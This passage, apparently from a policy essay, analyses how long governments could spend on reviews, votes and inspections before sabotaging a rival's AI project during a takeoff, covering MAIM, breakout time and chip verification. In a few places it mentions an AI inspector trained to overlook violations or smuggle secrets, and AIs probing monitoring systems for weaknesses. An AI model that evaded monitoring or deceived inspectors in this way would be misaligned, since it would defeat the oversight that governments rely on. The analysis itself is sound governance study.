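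Legal review need not take long. Justice Department lawyers gave their advice on the American air strikes on Libya before the first attack on 19 March 2011, and issued their written opinion on 1 April.

### What a legislature can do in three days

Congress took three days to authorise force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President Bush signed the resolution on 18 September. The White House's first draft would also have let him use force to pre-empt future terrorism or aggression by anyone, but legislators removed that permission. Congress therefore limited preventive war even when it voted very fast, although later presidents stretched the resolution to cover groups that did not exist in 2001.

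The 2002 vote on Iraq took longer and achieved less. The White House sent Congress a draft on 19 September, both chambers had approved a resolution by 11 October, and Bush signed it on 16 October. Most members accepted the flawed intelligence estimate. They also voted before United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq, giving up the chance to consider the inspectors' findings. In January 1991, Congress voted on war with Iraq only four days after the president's request, but it had watched the military build-up for five months. A short formal procedure can work well if legislators already understand the question.

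Without preparation, legislators may react much as Kennedy's advisers did on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis. When Kennedy showed congressional leaders the evidence on 22 October, several wanted stronger action than he had chosen. He thought they would have agreed with him if they had discussed it for five days, as he and his advisers had. A vote within hours of a first briefing might therefore make an attack more likely.

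A required vote can also give diplomats time to negotiate. After a chemical attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, the British House of Commons voted against military action on 29 August, and two days later President Obama said he would ask Congress for authority to strike Syria. Before either chamber had voted, the United States and Russia agreed on 14 September that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. The agreement was only a partial success, because Syria kept some of the weapons and used them again. Washington lost little by waiting those two weeks, because Syria could not gain a decisive advantage in that time, whereas an AI project late in a takeoff might.

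In practice, American law does not require such a vote for most short attacks. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to end the operation after 60 days unless Congress approves it. He may take up to 30 more days to withdraw the troops. The 48-hour and 60-day periods start once the operation is under way, and a cyberattack on a data centre could be over in minutes, before either period ends.

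A bill first introduced in 2016 by Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey would come closer to restraining the president. It would forbid the president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised a nuclear strike. The president could still respond to a nuclear attack without a vote. Congress has never passed the bill, but its structure would suit maiming attacks. A similar law would require a president to get approval before starting an attack on a foreign AI project, but not before responding to one. An ordinary resolution would be a more realistic requirement than a declaration of war, which Congress last made in 1942.

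One objection to a public vote is that it would warn the target. A debate about bombing a rival's data centre would give the rival's engineers days to copy their models to other sites. If the attack depended on secret access to the rival's network, the engineers would also start looking for the intruder.

US law protects secrecy by requiring the government to notify Congress of an operation rather than get its consent. For a covert action, the president must approve a written finding and normally inform the intelligence committees of both chambers in advance. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight senior members of Congress, who can object in private but cannot veto the operation. The rules are looser for military cyber operations, which are probably the form of sabotage a government would try first. Since 2018 Congress has treated secret military cyber operations as traditional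 military activities, outside the covert-action rules, and in sensitive cases the Pentagon need only notify the defence committees within 48 hours afterwards.

Congress could vote in secret, as it did in January 1811, when it authorised President Madison to occupy East Florida under certain conditions and kept the law unpublished for several years. Keeping a secret among 535 members would be much harder today, and voters could not judge a decision they knew nothing about. Requiring a small committee's consent would be more practical, though a weaker check than a full vote. It would still be stronger than just giving notice, because the committee could refuse.

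Votes also restrain a government only if its legislature can refuse its requests. Russia's upper house unanimously approved the use of troops abroad on 22 February 2022, the day President Putin asked for it. China's legislature has no record of refusing its leaders on such a matter. If an American company leads in AI, the most likely saboteurs are therefore states where requiring a vote would delay the decision by only hours and catch no errors.

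### Demands to look inside

An inspection can show whether a suspicion is correct. In Arnold's example, inspectors who found an ordinary cloud computing service would save the accusing state from a pointless attack. How long they need depends on whether the target has already agreed to let them in.

The fastest arrangement is the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that most countries have concluded with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It lets inspectors visit a location on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. Before a visit to resolve a question about a country's declarations, they normally have to give the government a chance to explain.

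The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member country to demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another. The Executive Council can block the demand within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The target gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border, must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, and must allow up to 84 hours for the inspection. With the minimum notice and every stage running to its limit, the process takes eight and a half days, and the final report can take another 30 days. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a false accusation would be embarrassing and partly because the target might demand an inspection in return.

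The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed up to 24 days to resolve a dispute over access to undeclared sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to reach an arrangement, a commission of the parties had seven more to settle the matter, and Iran then had three to comply. Critics said this was long enough to hide small experiments. Supporters answered that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove.

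Short-notice inspections alone would not work for AI, because an operator can switch chips from automated research to customers' requests in minutes and delete the records. An inspector who arrived the next day might find the chips doing exactly what the company claimed. Even two hours' notice could be too long, unless tamper-resistant equipment installed in advance had recorded what the chips were doing.

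### Iraq and the limits of looking

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, 19 days after the Security Council demanded full access. They left 111 days later, on 18 March 2003, two days before the American-led invasion began. In that time, the UN commission responsible for chemical, biological and missile inspections carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but it found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy.

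The inspectors caught errors. On 7 March the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, which his agency had received only about a month earlier, were not authentic. He also reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, the American government's own search confirmed that Iraq had had no stockpiles.

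The inspections did not prevent the war. The American and British governments took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had hidden its weapons successfully, and their troops were already in position. Hans Blix, who led the UN commission, said on 7 March that verifying Iraq's disarmament would take months, not weeks or years. Nothing obliged the US government to wait or to accept the result. An inspection restrains a government only if that government has said beforehand which findings would make it stand down.

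AI inspectors would also find it hard to prove an absence. They could show that one data centre was not running a recursion, but could not rule out that another site was. They could more easily check a specific accusation about a specific building.

The Iraqi timetable also depended on earlier preparation. The Security Council created the UN commission in December 1999, so the commission had almost three years to recruit and train staff before its first inspection. No comparable body exists for AI. If a government demanded an inspection tomorrow, both sides would have to find experts they trusted and agree on what those experts could see before any of the short deadlines in existing treaties became relevant.

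### Threatening a state into openness

A state with no treaty right to inspect might try to gain access by threatening sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because the threat depends on the inspections it is supposed to produce.

In his MIRI essay, Abecassis sees one way out in threatening things that are easier to observe than a recursion, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. A state could threaten to damage a rival's other industries unless the rival opened its data centres. He says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. He adds that anyone who gained access this way would need to scrutinise it as closely as possible.

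A less drastic solution is to make refusal of access the red line. A government would know if a rival turned inspectors away. It would still need a reason to name a particular site, but stolen messages or unusual staff movements could provide one without proving that a recursion had begun. This avoids the circular problem as long as a government needs less evidence to demand an inspection than to launch an attack.

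But innocent states also refuse inspections. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors for years, partly because he wanted Iran to believe he might still have banned weapons. An AI company would worry about its trade secrets, and its government would have good reason to worry about espionage, because American intelligence used a UN inspection mission in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An inspector inside a data centre might steal a model or discover how best to sabotage it. Refusal should therefore make a government more suspicious, but it isn't proof of guilt.

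Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres as a possible verification measure. An AI inspector could in principle examine secret material and report only whether the site complied, though both sides would first have to trust the inspector. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect openness to grow in stages, with deterrence resting at first on spying and sabotage, and formal verification added later. That answers Abecassis if the process has years to develop, but it offers little help to a government that has no access when the takeoff begins.

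### The total delay

| Brake | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Cuba, 1962 | 3 days to change course, 6 to the announcement |
| Review | Intelligence estimate on Iraq, 2002 | Almost 3 weeks |
| Vote | Congress, September 2001 | 3 days, plus 4 to signature |
| Vote | Congress, January 1991 | 4 days from the president's request |
| Vote | Congress, September–October 2002 | 22 days, plus 5 to signature |
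| Inspection | Additional Protocol | 2 or 24 hours' notice |
| Inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention | About 8.5 days, plus up to 30 for the report |
| Inspection | Iran agreement, 2015 | Up to 24 days to gain access |
| Inspection | Iraq, 2002–2003 | 111 days, unfinished |

Suppose a government holds a review as long as Kennedy's, then a vote as quick as the one in 2001, then a challenge inspection that runs to the chemical convention's time limits. The three steps take about two and a half weeks, not counting the signature and the final report. If the review instead takes 20 days, the vote 22, access to the site 24, and the inspection itself three and a half, the total is about ten weeks.

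The three-month takeoff in the earlier example left six weeks to deliberate, which is enough for the quick sequence but not the slow one. If the government ran all three slow procedures at once, they would take about four weeks and fit too, but legislators would debate before the inspectors had reported, as they did in 2002. It might be better to hold the debate during the inspection and the vote just after it. All these totals hold only if the rival has agreed to inspections and the inspectors are ready to go.

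### What the target does in the meantime

Unlike a secret review, a public vote or an inspection demand alerts the target that someone is considering an attack, and the target might respond by trying to finish first.

It could do so only if it had resources in reserve. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers. By cutting off the customers, it could double its research computing, so a 24-day delay would give it up to 48 days of research at the earlier rate. It might also skip safety tests, which would make an accident more likely. A project already running at full speed would gain much less from the warning, though it would still make progress during any delay.

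Hiding evidence is easier than speeding up research. In early 2012, the IAEA asked Iran for access to a building at Parchin, a military site where it suspected past nuclear weapons work. Satellite images then showed demolition and earth removal. Inspectors took no samples there until September 2015, and the agency concluded that Iran's activities had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. A company could copy an AI model to another site in hours, and satellite images would not show it.

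A fixed deadline prevents a delay like the one at Parchin. If the target knows that the accusing government will be free to attack again after ten days, it gains nothing by negotiating endlessly over the terms of access. The government also knows in advance the most time it can lose, and can compare that with the time it believes it has to spare. Whether the information is worth the delay depends on how likely it is to change the government's decision.

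The deadline does not help if the rival can finish within it. The rival knows its own progress better than the government that sets the limit, so if the government announces a 30-day procedure, the rival could learn exactly how much time it has. Abecassis's worry about late red lines also applies, because a government that waits until the final weeks of a takeoff may not have even ten days.

Deadlines can also make an attack more likely. In 2025, President Trump gave Iran 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement. Israel attacked on the 61st day, although American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again two days later. Schmitt thinks one could argue either way about whether diplomacy still had a chance. A rule for maiming attacks could reduce this danger if the end of the deadline only restored the option to attack, and using that option required a new decision.

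A government could also ask the rival to pause the suspect project while inspectors travel and work. Satellites can partly check whether a large data centre has shut down, because its cooling equipment then gives off less heat. If the pause is real, the inspection uses up almost none of the slack. A company with nothing to hide would lose some revenue, but far less than it would in an attack. But a rival with secret sites could keep working at them. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba had a similar gap. It stopped ships from bringing more weapons, but Soviet crews kept preparing the missiles already there until Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove them.

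## What is lost by waiting

A government loses something by deliberating for a month only if sabotage would have achieved more at the start than at the end. That depends on how much sabotage can damage an AI project, and on whether the project becomes harder to damage as the takeoff proceeds.

### How much sabotage slows a project

One researcher has modelled military attacks on American and Chinese AI infrastructure and estimates that they would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. The model starts from forecasts of each country's computing power and of software improvements, removes some of the computing power, and calculates how much later the country would reach a given level of AI. The researcher varied the share of chips lost, whether the supply of new chips also stopped, whether the attacks continued, and whether the victim's government gave the surviving chips to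 its leading company.

Sabotage is most effective early, when a government has the least evidence that it is necessary. Years before superintelligence, a rival depends mainly on chips that do not exist yet, so interrupting the supply causes a long delay. In the final year, most of the chips it needs are already running, and no attack in the model delayed it by more than three years.

The victim can also recover part of the loss. In one of the model's middle scenarios, the delay almost disappeared when the government gave nine-tenths of the surviving chips to the leading company. After the mildest attacks, that company could end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

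These results assume that the victim keeps racing after an attack on its territory. Delaney thinks it somewhat more likely that the United States would back down, in which case a short physical delay could lead to a much longer political one. But Delaney doubts that either side would use the time well. A country that had just been attacked would probably move its research into protected sites under military control, and would have less reason to treat the attacker generously if it later won.

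In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion about milder methods. Developers measure a model's performance throughout training, so they could notice tampering and return to the last good copy. He says Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips vary in type and belong to different operators, who could cut the power before an attack spread to most of the chips. Even missile strikes did not halt AI development in his tabletop exercises, though he admits that his sample is small.

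*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from a larger set of games, 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies. Disruptions to the chip supply tended to slow AI without stopping it, and made players trust each other less. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to keep the leader from finishing. Military conflict never improved the final stage of a game, partly because it gave players a strong incentive to rush to deploy their most powerful AI.

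The evidence from these games consists of three facilitators' recollections, and the rules of the game partly determine how much a disruption slows research. But a model of chip losses leaves out the harm from the rush to deploy, and an attack meant to prevent a loss of control could make the victim less careful.

Supporters of MAIM expect more from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They add that a leader that tried to protect itself against every kind of attack would lose time and effort it needs to stay competitive. Delaney notes the related argument that computing power is relatively easy to sabotage or destroy because it is now very centralised.

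The two sides are closer on the facts than they seem, since the model also points to a delay of roughly "months or years". They disagree about how useful that delay would be. Two years could be enough to negotiate an agreement or catch up, but if the rival gains nothing in that time and the leader then resumes at full speed, the delay only postpones defeat.

### What could close the window

A project could limit the damage from losing its data centres by copying its work to other sites. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a hypothetical state that secretly breaks an agreement to limit AI. As its takeoff proceeds, the state keeps sending copies of its latest model and research findings elsewhere. If its rivals then destroy its data centres, it still has a decisive head start in the race to rebuild.

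A copy is of little use without chips to run it, so copying ends the opportunity for sabotage only if enough computing power survives elsewhere or the leader can replace it quickly. A backup from the ninth month of a takeoff also contains far more progress than one from the second, so a government that attacks later destroys a smaller share of what its rival has achieved.

Delaney notes that the leader could continue in hardened underground sites or spread its training across many locations, though either would take longer. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better chips and distributed training will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for advancing AI, and concludes that sabotage cannot hold AI back permanently. Few of these changes could happen during a takeoff of a few months unless the leader had prepared for them. They could happen over three years, so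 a slow takeoff does not guarantee a long window for sabotage.

Better defences could end the opportunity for sabotage sooner. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that both sides will run out of usable methods, as each uses up the ones it has while the other strengthens its defences. Exploiting a software flaw usually reveals it, so the same method may not work twice.

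Quiet methods of sabotage, such as cyberattacks, would probably stop working first. A company with excellent network security could still lose a data centre to a missile. A government that waited would then be left with options that were more violent and harder to reverse, and it would have to consider more in less time.

However, the window might stay open after superintelligence arrives. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead before it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable.

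If sabotage remains possible until the leader can defeat a nuclear-armed rival, even a three-week takeoff leaves the rival more than two years to decide. But if the leader can make itself immune to sabotage within weeks of reaching superintelligence, the rival loses that option long before the leader can win a war. The evidence for either possibility is thin. The estimate that the leader would need two to five years to gain that military ability is one blogger's judgement, and nobody has tested how well a superintelligent system could defend a data centre.

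### A rule for waiting

A simple rule can show how these considerations combine. It is only an illustration, and no government is known to use it. Suppose analysts have good reason to suspect a rival, and the government can either attack now or spend a fixed time checking and then attack unless the check clears the rival. Waiting is better if

**(1 − p) × r × C > p × h × L**

Here p is the probability that the threat is real, r is the share of false alarms that the check exposes, and C is the harm from a mistaken attack. The probability that the window closes during the check is h, and L is the loss if it does. The left side is the expected harm from the mistaken attacks that the check prevents. The right side is the expected loss from acting too late.

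Suppose the check exposes half of all false alarms and a closed window is ten times as bad as a mistaken attack. If the threat has a 50% chance of being real, the left side is 0.25C and the right side is 5hC, so waiting is better if h is below 5%. If the threat has only a 10% chance of being real, waiting is better if h is below 45%.

In an earlier example, one warning sign raised the probability of a recursion from 5% to 32%, and a second independent sign raised it to 81%. With one sign, a government could accept about an 11% risk of losing the chance to act while it checked further, but with two it could accept only about 1%. Further checks are most useful when the evidence is still weak, which is also when a government is most likely to have time for them.

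L should include only the harm that a timely attack would have prevented. If sabotage would only delay a rival's success by two years, the government loses those two years by waiting, not its whole future. Halving L doubles the acceptable risk, from 5% to 10% at even odds. Abecassis's doubts about sabotage therefore weaken the case for haste as well as the case for MAIM.

### Three takeoffs

Suppose a government needs two months to detect a recursion and one month to carry out an attack. The table compares three possible takeoff lengths, measured up to the point of no return, using the same values for r, C and L.

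| Length of takeoff | Slack | Added risk from a 30-day delay (h) | Waiting is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | About −10 weeks | 0 | 100% |
| 1 year | 9 months | 11% | 31% |
| 3 years | 33 months | 3% | 62% |

A government that knew it had nine months of slack could wait 30 days without risk, but in practice it would not know. The risks in the table assume that the last chance to order an attack is equally likely to come at any time within the slack. A one-month delay therefore has a one-in-nine chance of missing it in the one-year case and a one-in-33 chance in the three-year case.

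In the one-year case, a 30-day delay is too risky if the threat has a 50% chance of being real, but easily worthwhile if the chance is 10%. In the three-year case, the delay is worthwhile at both probabilities. In either case, if a government has very strong evidence and accepts the rule's other assumptions, it should attack rather than wait 30 days.

The three-week takeoff has negative slack. It ends more than five weeks before the government detects it, and an attack ordered on the day of detection takes effect about ten weeks too late. Delaying the attack for a check therefore adds no risk, and the check can still prevent a mistaken attack on a harmless project.

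Brakes do the most harm when the slack is positive but short. A four-month takeoff would leave one month of slack, and a 30-day delay would use all of it. With the values above, waiting would then be worse than attacking if the threat was more than about 5% likely to be real. An attack is better than doing nothing only above about 9%, so a 30-day brake would do harm in every case where an attack made sense.

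A shorter check could still be useful. If three days were enough to expose a quarter of false alarms, waiting would be better than attacking at once whenever the threat was less than 20% likely to be real. In the one-year takeoff, a six-day review that exposed a quarter of false alarms would be worthwhile up to a probability of about 53%, compared with 31% for a 30-day review that exposed half. The 30-day review is the better of the two only when the probability is below about 22%. A review is worth extending only while each extra day catches enough further mistakes to justify the added risk.

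The table crudely assumes that the window is equally likely to close on any day. In an accelerating takeoff, the leader gains most of its new abilities near the end, so an early delay is probably safer than the table shows and a late one more dangerous. The three-year case also assumes that the leader doesn't secure its project against sabotage during that time. If it did so after 18 months, the slack would fall to 15 months and the risk from a 30-day delay would rise to about 7%.

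### When days could be decisive

Forethought describes how a very short slack could become normal. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause software progress around 2030 but keep adding chips. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as when the pause began, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the pause could take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

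Plan A would also make detection and attack faster. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, and its chips would need regular permission from the other to keep running. If detection and attack then took one day each, a two-week takeoff would leave 12 days of slack, and a six-day review would have an even chance of missing the last opportunity. Forethought warns that a delay of a few days could be fatal.

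It suggests a possible remedy, in which highly reliable AI systems would bomb the data centres without human approval whenever they detected a violation. As with the automatic sabotage discussed earlier, nobody could catch a false alarm before the attack. Forethought expects that the attack would have to include chip factories and robots as well as data centres, and would destroy most of the physical economy. If a mistaken attack were as bad as missing the window to act, a six-day review that caught a quarter of false alarms would be better than an immediate attack whenever the probability of a real violation was below about 33%.

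Given those consequences, an automatic attack would be better than doing nothing only if most alarms were real. Forethought acknowledges that reliable detection would be difficult against an opponent with millions of expert-level AIs searching for weaknesses in the monitoring system. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's computing power but has no actual decision procedures. Without them, two governments with the same evidence could disagree about whether to attack, and neither would know what the other was likely to do.

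### An unlimited loss

The main objection to any such rule is that a government might regard the loss of its independence, or human extinction, as infinitely bad. If L is infinite, only a delay that carries no risk can satisfy the rule.

But C may include a nuclear war, so the earlier argument against treating a missed threat as an infinite loss applies here too. The government has to compare the probabilities of the two catastrophes.

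Suppose it considers nuclear war and subjugation equally bad. If a mistaken strike had a 10% chance of causing nuclear war, and its other costs were small by comparison, L would be ten times C, as in the examples above. If the chance of nuclear war were 1%, L would be 100 times C, and at even odds the acceptable risk from waiting would fall from 5% to 0.5%. In the one-year takeoff, this would reduce the longest worthwhile delay from about two weeks to little more than a day.

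No record exists from which to calculate the chance of nuclear war. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 did not lead to one, but it gives little indication of how Washington or Beijing would respond to a peacetime strike on its leading AI project. Iran was already in conflict with the United States and had no nuclear weapons, and the data centres were on the territory of other countries.

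The size of L is also uncertain. If CNAS is right that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, the loss may be smaller than a government might fear in a crisis. Even if no state gained dominance, a loss of control over AI could be just as bad for the attacker, but an attack that only delayed such an accident would prevent less of that loss.

### What the rule leaves out

The rival might retaliate against an attack even if the suspicion was correct. A government that misses its chance to attack avoids this retaliation, so the net loss from waiting is L minus the harm retaliation would do. If retaliation against a justified attack does as much harm as a mistaken attack, the acceptable risk at even odds rises only slightly, from 5% to about 5.6%. If it does half as much harm as missing the chance to attack, the acceptable risk doubles from 5% to 10%.

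The check might also clear a dangerous rival. When a rival is as likely to be dangerous as not, the expected loss from wrongly clearing one real threat in 20 cancels the benefit of exposing half the false alarms, even if the government never loses its chance to sabotage the rival. Inspectors could easily do that much harm by visiting the wrong building. The government can reduce this danger by continuing to watch a project after clearing it, but only if it still has time to reverse its judgement.

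The rule also ignores a government's options besides attacking or waiting. Frelinger and Mueller favour making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and do not propose restricting the adversary's progress. Mazarr would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience rather than threaten preventive war. If such measures worked, they would reduce the harm from missing the window for an attack, and a government could start many of them while still reviewing the evidence. The rule therefore probably undervalues waiting when these alternatives are good.

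Officials could estimate some of these values before a crisis. CNAS recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If the organisers sometimes made the threat a false alarm, they could measure how often participants noticed and how many days it took them. The results would give a rough estimate of r, for which there is no AI-specific evidence.

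### Lighter brakes for reversible acts

The examples so far leave out differences in how much harm an attack does. A missile strike can kill people and start a war, while an interruption that forces a company to restart a training run from a saved copy might set it back a week. A mistaken interruption is much easier to repair, so preventing it justifies a shorter delay.

Suppose that a reversible act does a hundredth as much harm as a strike if it is a mistake, but prevents only a tenth as much of the loss. The loss from missing the opportunity is then 100 times the harm from a mistake, compared with ten times for a strike. In the one-year takeoff, the longest worthwhile check falls from almost two weeks to about a day and a third if the threat has a 50% chance of being real, and from about four months to 12 days if it has a 10% chance.

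One reasonable arrangement would be:

| Act | Consequence of a mistake | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Interference that the target can undo | Days or weeks of lost work | Second review within about a day, then notice to a legislative committee |
| Lasting damage to equipment, with little danger to people | Months of lost work, and possible retaliation | Several days of review, and the committee's consent |
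| Strike on a data centre | Deaths, and possibly war | Full review, inspection demand with a deadline, and a vote where the slack allows |

Starting at the top of this list could also allow more time for the harder decision. If a reversible act slowed the project by three months, the slack in the one-year case would rise from nine months to 12. The risk from a 30-day delay before a strike would then fall from about 11% to about 8%. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before a full war.

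Players of Intelligence Rising seem to have made a similar distinction. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, many of them saw cyberattacks as breaking fewer norms than military force. But the facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military power, perhaps because players could do it in secret. The victim of a mild attack might see it as preparation for a severe one.

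Lighter review requirements could also encourage overuse of sabotage. A government that needs only a one-day review might interfere with every suspicious project, and each attempt could reveal a method it would need later. Disrupting the same company every week for a year can also do as much damage as one severe attack, without any single decision receiving serious scrutiny. A limit on the total disruption allowed before a fuller review would prevent this.

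The method of an attack is also a poor guide to its severity. Tampering is reversible only if the developer discovers it. A hidden fault in a model that later helps to run a hospital or a power grid could kill people who have nothing to do with the race. A government should therefore choose the check on an act according to its worst plausible effect, even when the planners expect mild effects.

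## Ways to gain time before a crisis

A government can do little to gain time in the last weeks of a rival's takeoff, but it can do a good deal in the years before. In the earlier example of a four-month takeoff, detection takes two months and the attack takes one, which leaves one month of slack. The table shows how much slack there would be if various preparations worked as intended.

| Preparation | What changes | Slack |
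|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 month |
| Monitoring cuts detection to a week | D falls | Almost 3 months |
| AI companies work at half the pace | T doubles | 5 months |
| The red line lies six months before the recursion | The clock starts earlier | 7 months |
| Better defences postpone the point of no return by a year | T grows | 13 months |

The sizes of these changes are only illustrative, and each preparation has its own obstacles.

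### Breakout time

Arms control experts measure a similar margin for nuclear weapons, called breakout time. It is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after it stopped respecting its limits. American officials put Iran's breakout time at two or three months before the 2015 nuclear agreement, which aimed to keep it at a year or more for a decade. They wanted a year so that inspectors could notice a violation and governments could try diplomacy and sanctions before anyone considered bombing.

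In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis applies the term to AI. The earlier red line he prefers, at chip production or the concentration of computing power, would lengthen the breakout time and add a term to the sum:

**Slack = M + T − D − A**

M is the time between crossing the red line and starting a recursion, and D now starts at the crossing. Suppose a state takes a year to build a forbidden data centre, and its rival needs two months to spot the construction and one month to carry out an attack. Even if the takeoff lasted only three weeks, the rival would have more than nine months to deliberate.

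Iran's breakout time reached a year only after it removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped almost all its enriched uranium abroad. The United States and China already have large concentrations of chips, and a recursion that ran on those would not cross a red line drawn at new factories or data centres. Abecassis's own first test for a red line is that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it. For this red line to pass, the leading states would have to shut down or break up some of the concentrations of chips they already have.

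Better software would also shrink the margin. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, an agreement that left each state with a tenth of the computing power needed for a recursion would lose its margin in just over two years. The parties could keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to observe. Iran's margin shrank for political reasons. The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, Iran then exceeded its limits, and in February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

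Abecassis accepts that an early red line would delay other benefits of advanced AI, because it would prevent advanced development altogether rather than restrict only its last stage. The 2015 agreement was less restrictive. It let Iran go on making reactor fuel, which needs far less enrichment than a bomb. AI has no such gap between peaceful and dangerous uses. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so monitoring would require deep access to a state's military and economic secrets. They would prefer leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware. This might restrain an arms race, but it would add little time before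 a recursion, because one could begin in a civilian company.

Export controls are the closest existing measure to an early limit. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such controls may slow a Chinese takeoff, but they restrict only China and could widen the American lead that gives China a motive for sabotage. A limit on both countries looks unlikely. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

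### Monitoring that is already in place

Having equipment and inspectors ready before a crisis would reduce D and shorten any inspection a government demanded during one. Hendrycks and Khoja name location verification as a possible method, as well as AI-assisted inspection. They call the technical work on such measures since the original MAIM paper early but promising.

Location verification uses the time signals take to travel to limit where a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer comes back within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which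 customers could choose to install. Optional software would not expose a state that wanted to hide its chips, and a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing.

Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors can rerun parts of the training and compare the results. They would not have to rerun much. If forbidden work made up 5% of the recorded segments, a random sample of 60 segments would include at least one forbidden one about 95% of the time.

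The inspectors would still have to distinguish a recursion from ordinary AI-assisted research. Both consist largely of AI systems writing and testing code, but in ordinary research people still choose the experiments and judge the results. Records from chips are poor evidence of whether people are doing this, so inspectors would also need to interview staff and read internal messages. Companies would resist that more than a count of their chips.

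Researchers disagree about how ready these methods are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. It concludes that states could eventually verify compliance by combining them, but that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), finding that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. How much new technology is needed depends on what the agreement requires states to verify. Counting chips at a known site needs little, but confirming that the site is not running a recursion, without exposing its secrets, needs a great deal.

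In 2026, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* still included faster development of verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other could reach agreements. If a takeoff began in the next year or two, governments could probably use satellites, basic location checks and human inspectors, but not sealed monitoring devices that both sides trusted.

AI-assisted inspection would take at least as long to prepare. Each side would worry that the other had trained the inspecting model to overlook something or to smuggle out secrets. The two governments would have to agree on the model, the hardware it ran on and the form of its report. They could rehearse all this at an unimportant data centre years before they needed it.

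### Secure against thieves, visible to rivals

Better security would lengthen D, because rivals learn much of what they know about AI companies by spying. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. He considers leaving AI infrastructure deliberately exposed as a form of reassurance. This would also shorten A by making an attack easier. He thinks the United States would find such exposure hard to arrange, because its AI industry is large, has many redundant parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

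Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation. But a company that keeps its security weak to reassure foreign analysts also leaves itself open to criminals, saboteurs and governments that want to steal the model.

A partial solution is to provide evidence about a project without giving access to it. A company could guard its models closely while giving inspectors records of how it used its chips. The order of these steps would matter, because if companies tightened security now and governments agreed on monitoring two years later, rivals could not see each other's projects well for two years, and the takeoff might happen in that time.

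### A slower frontier

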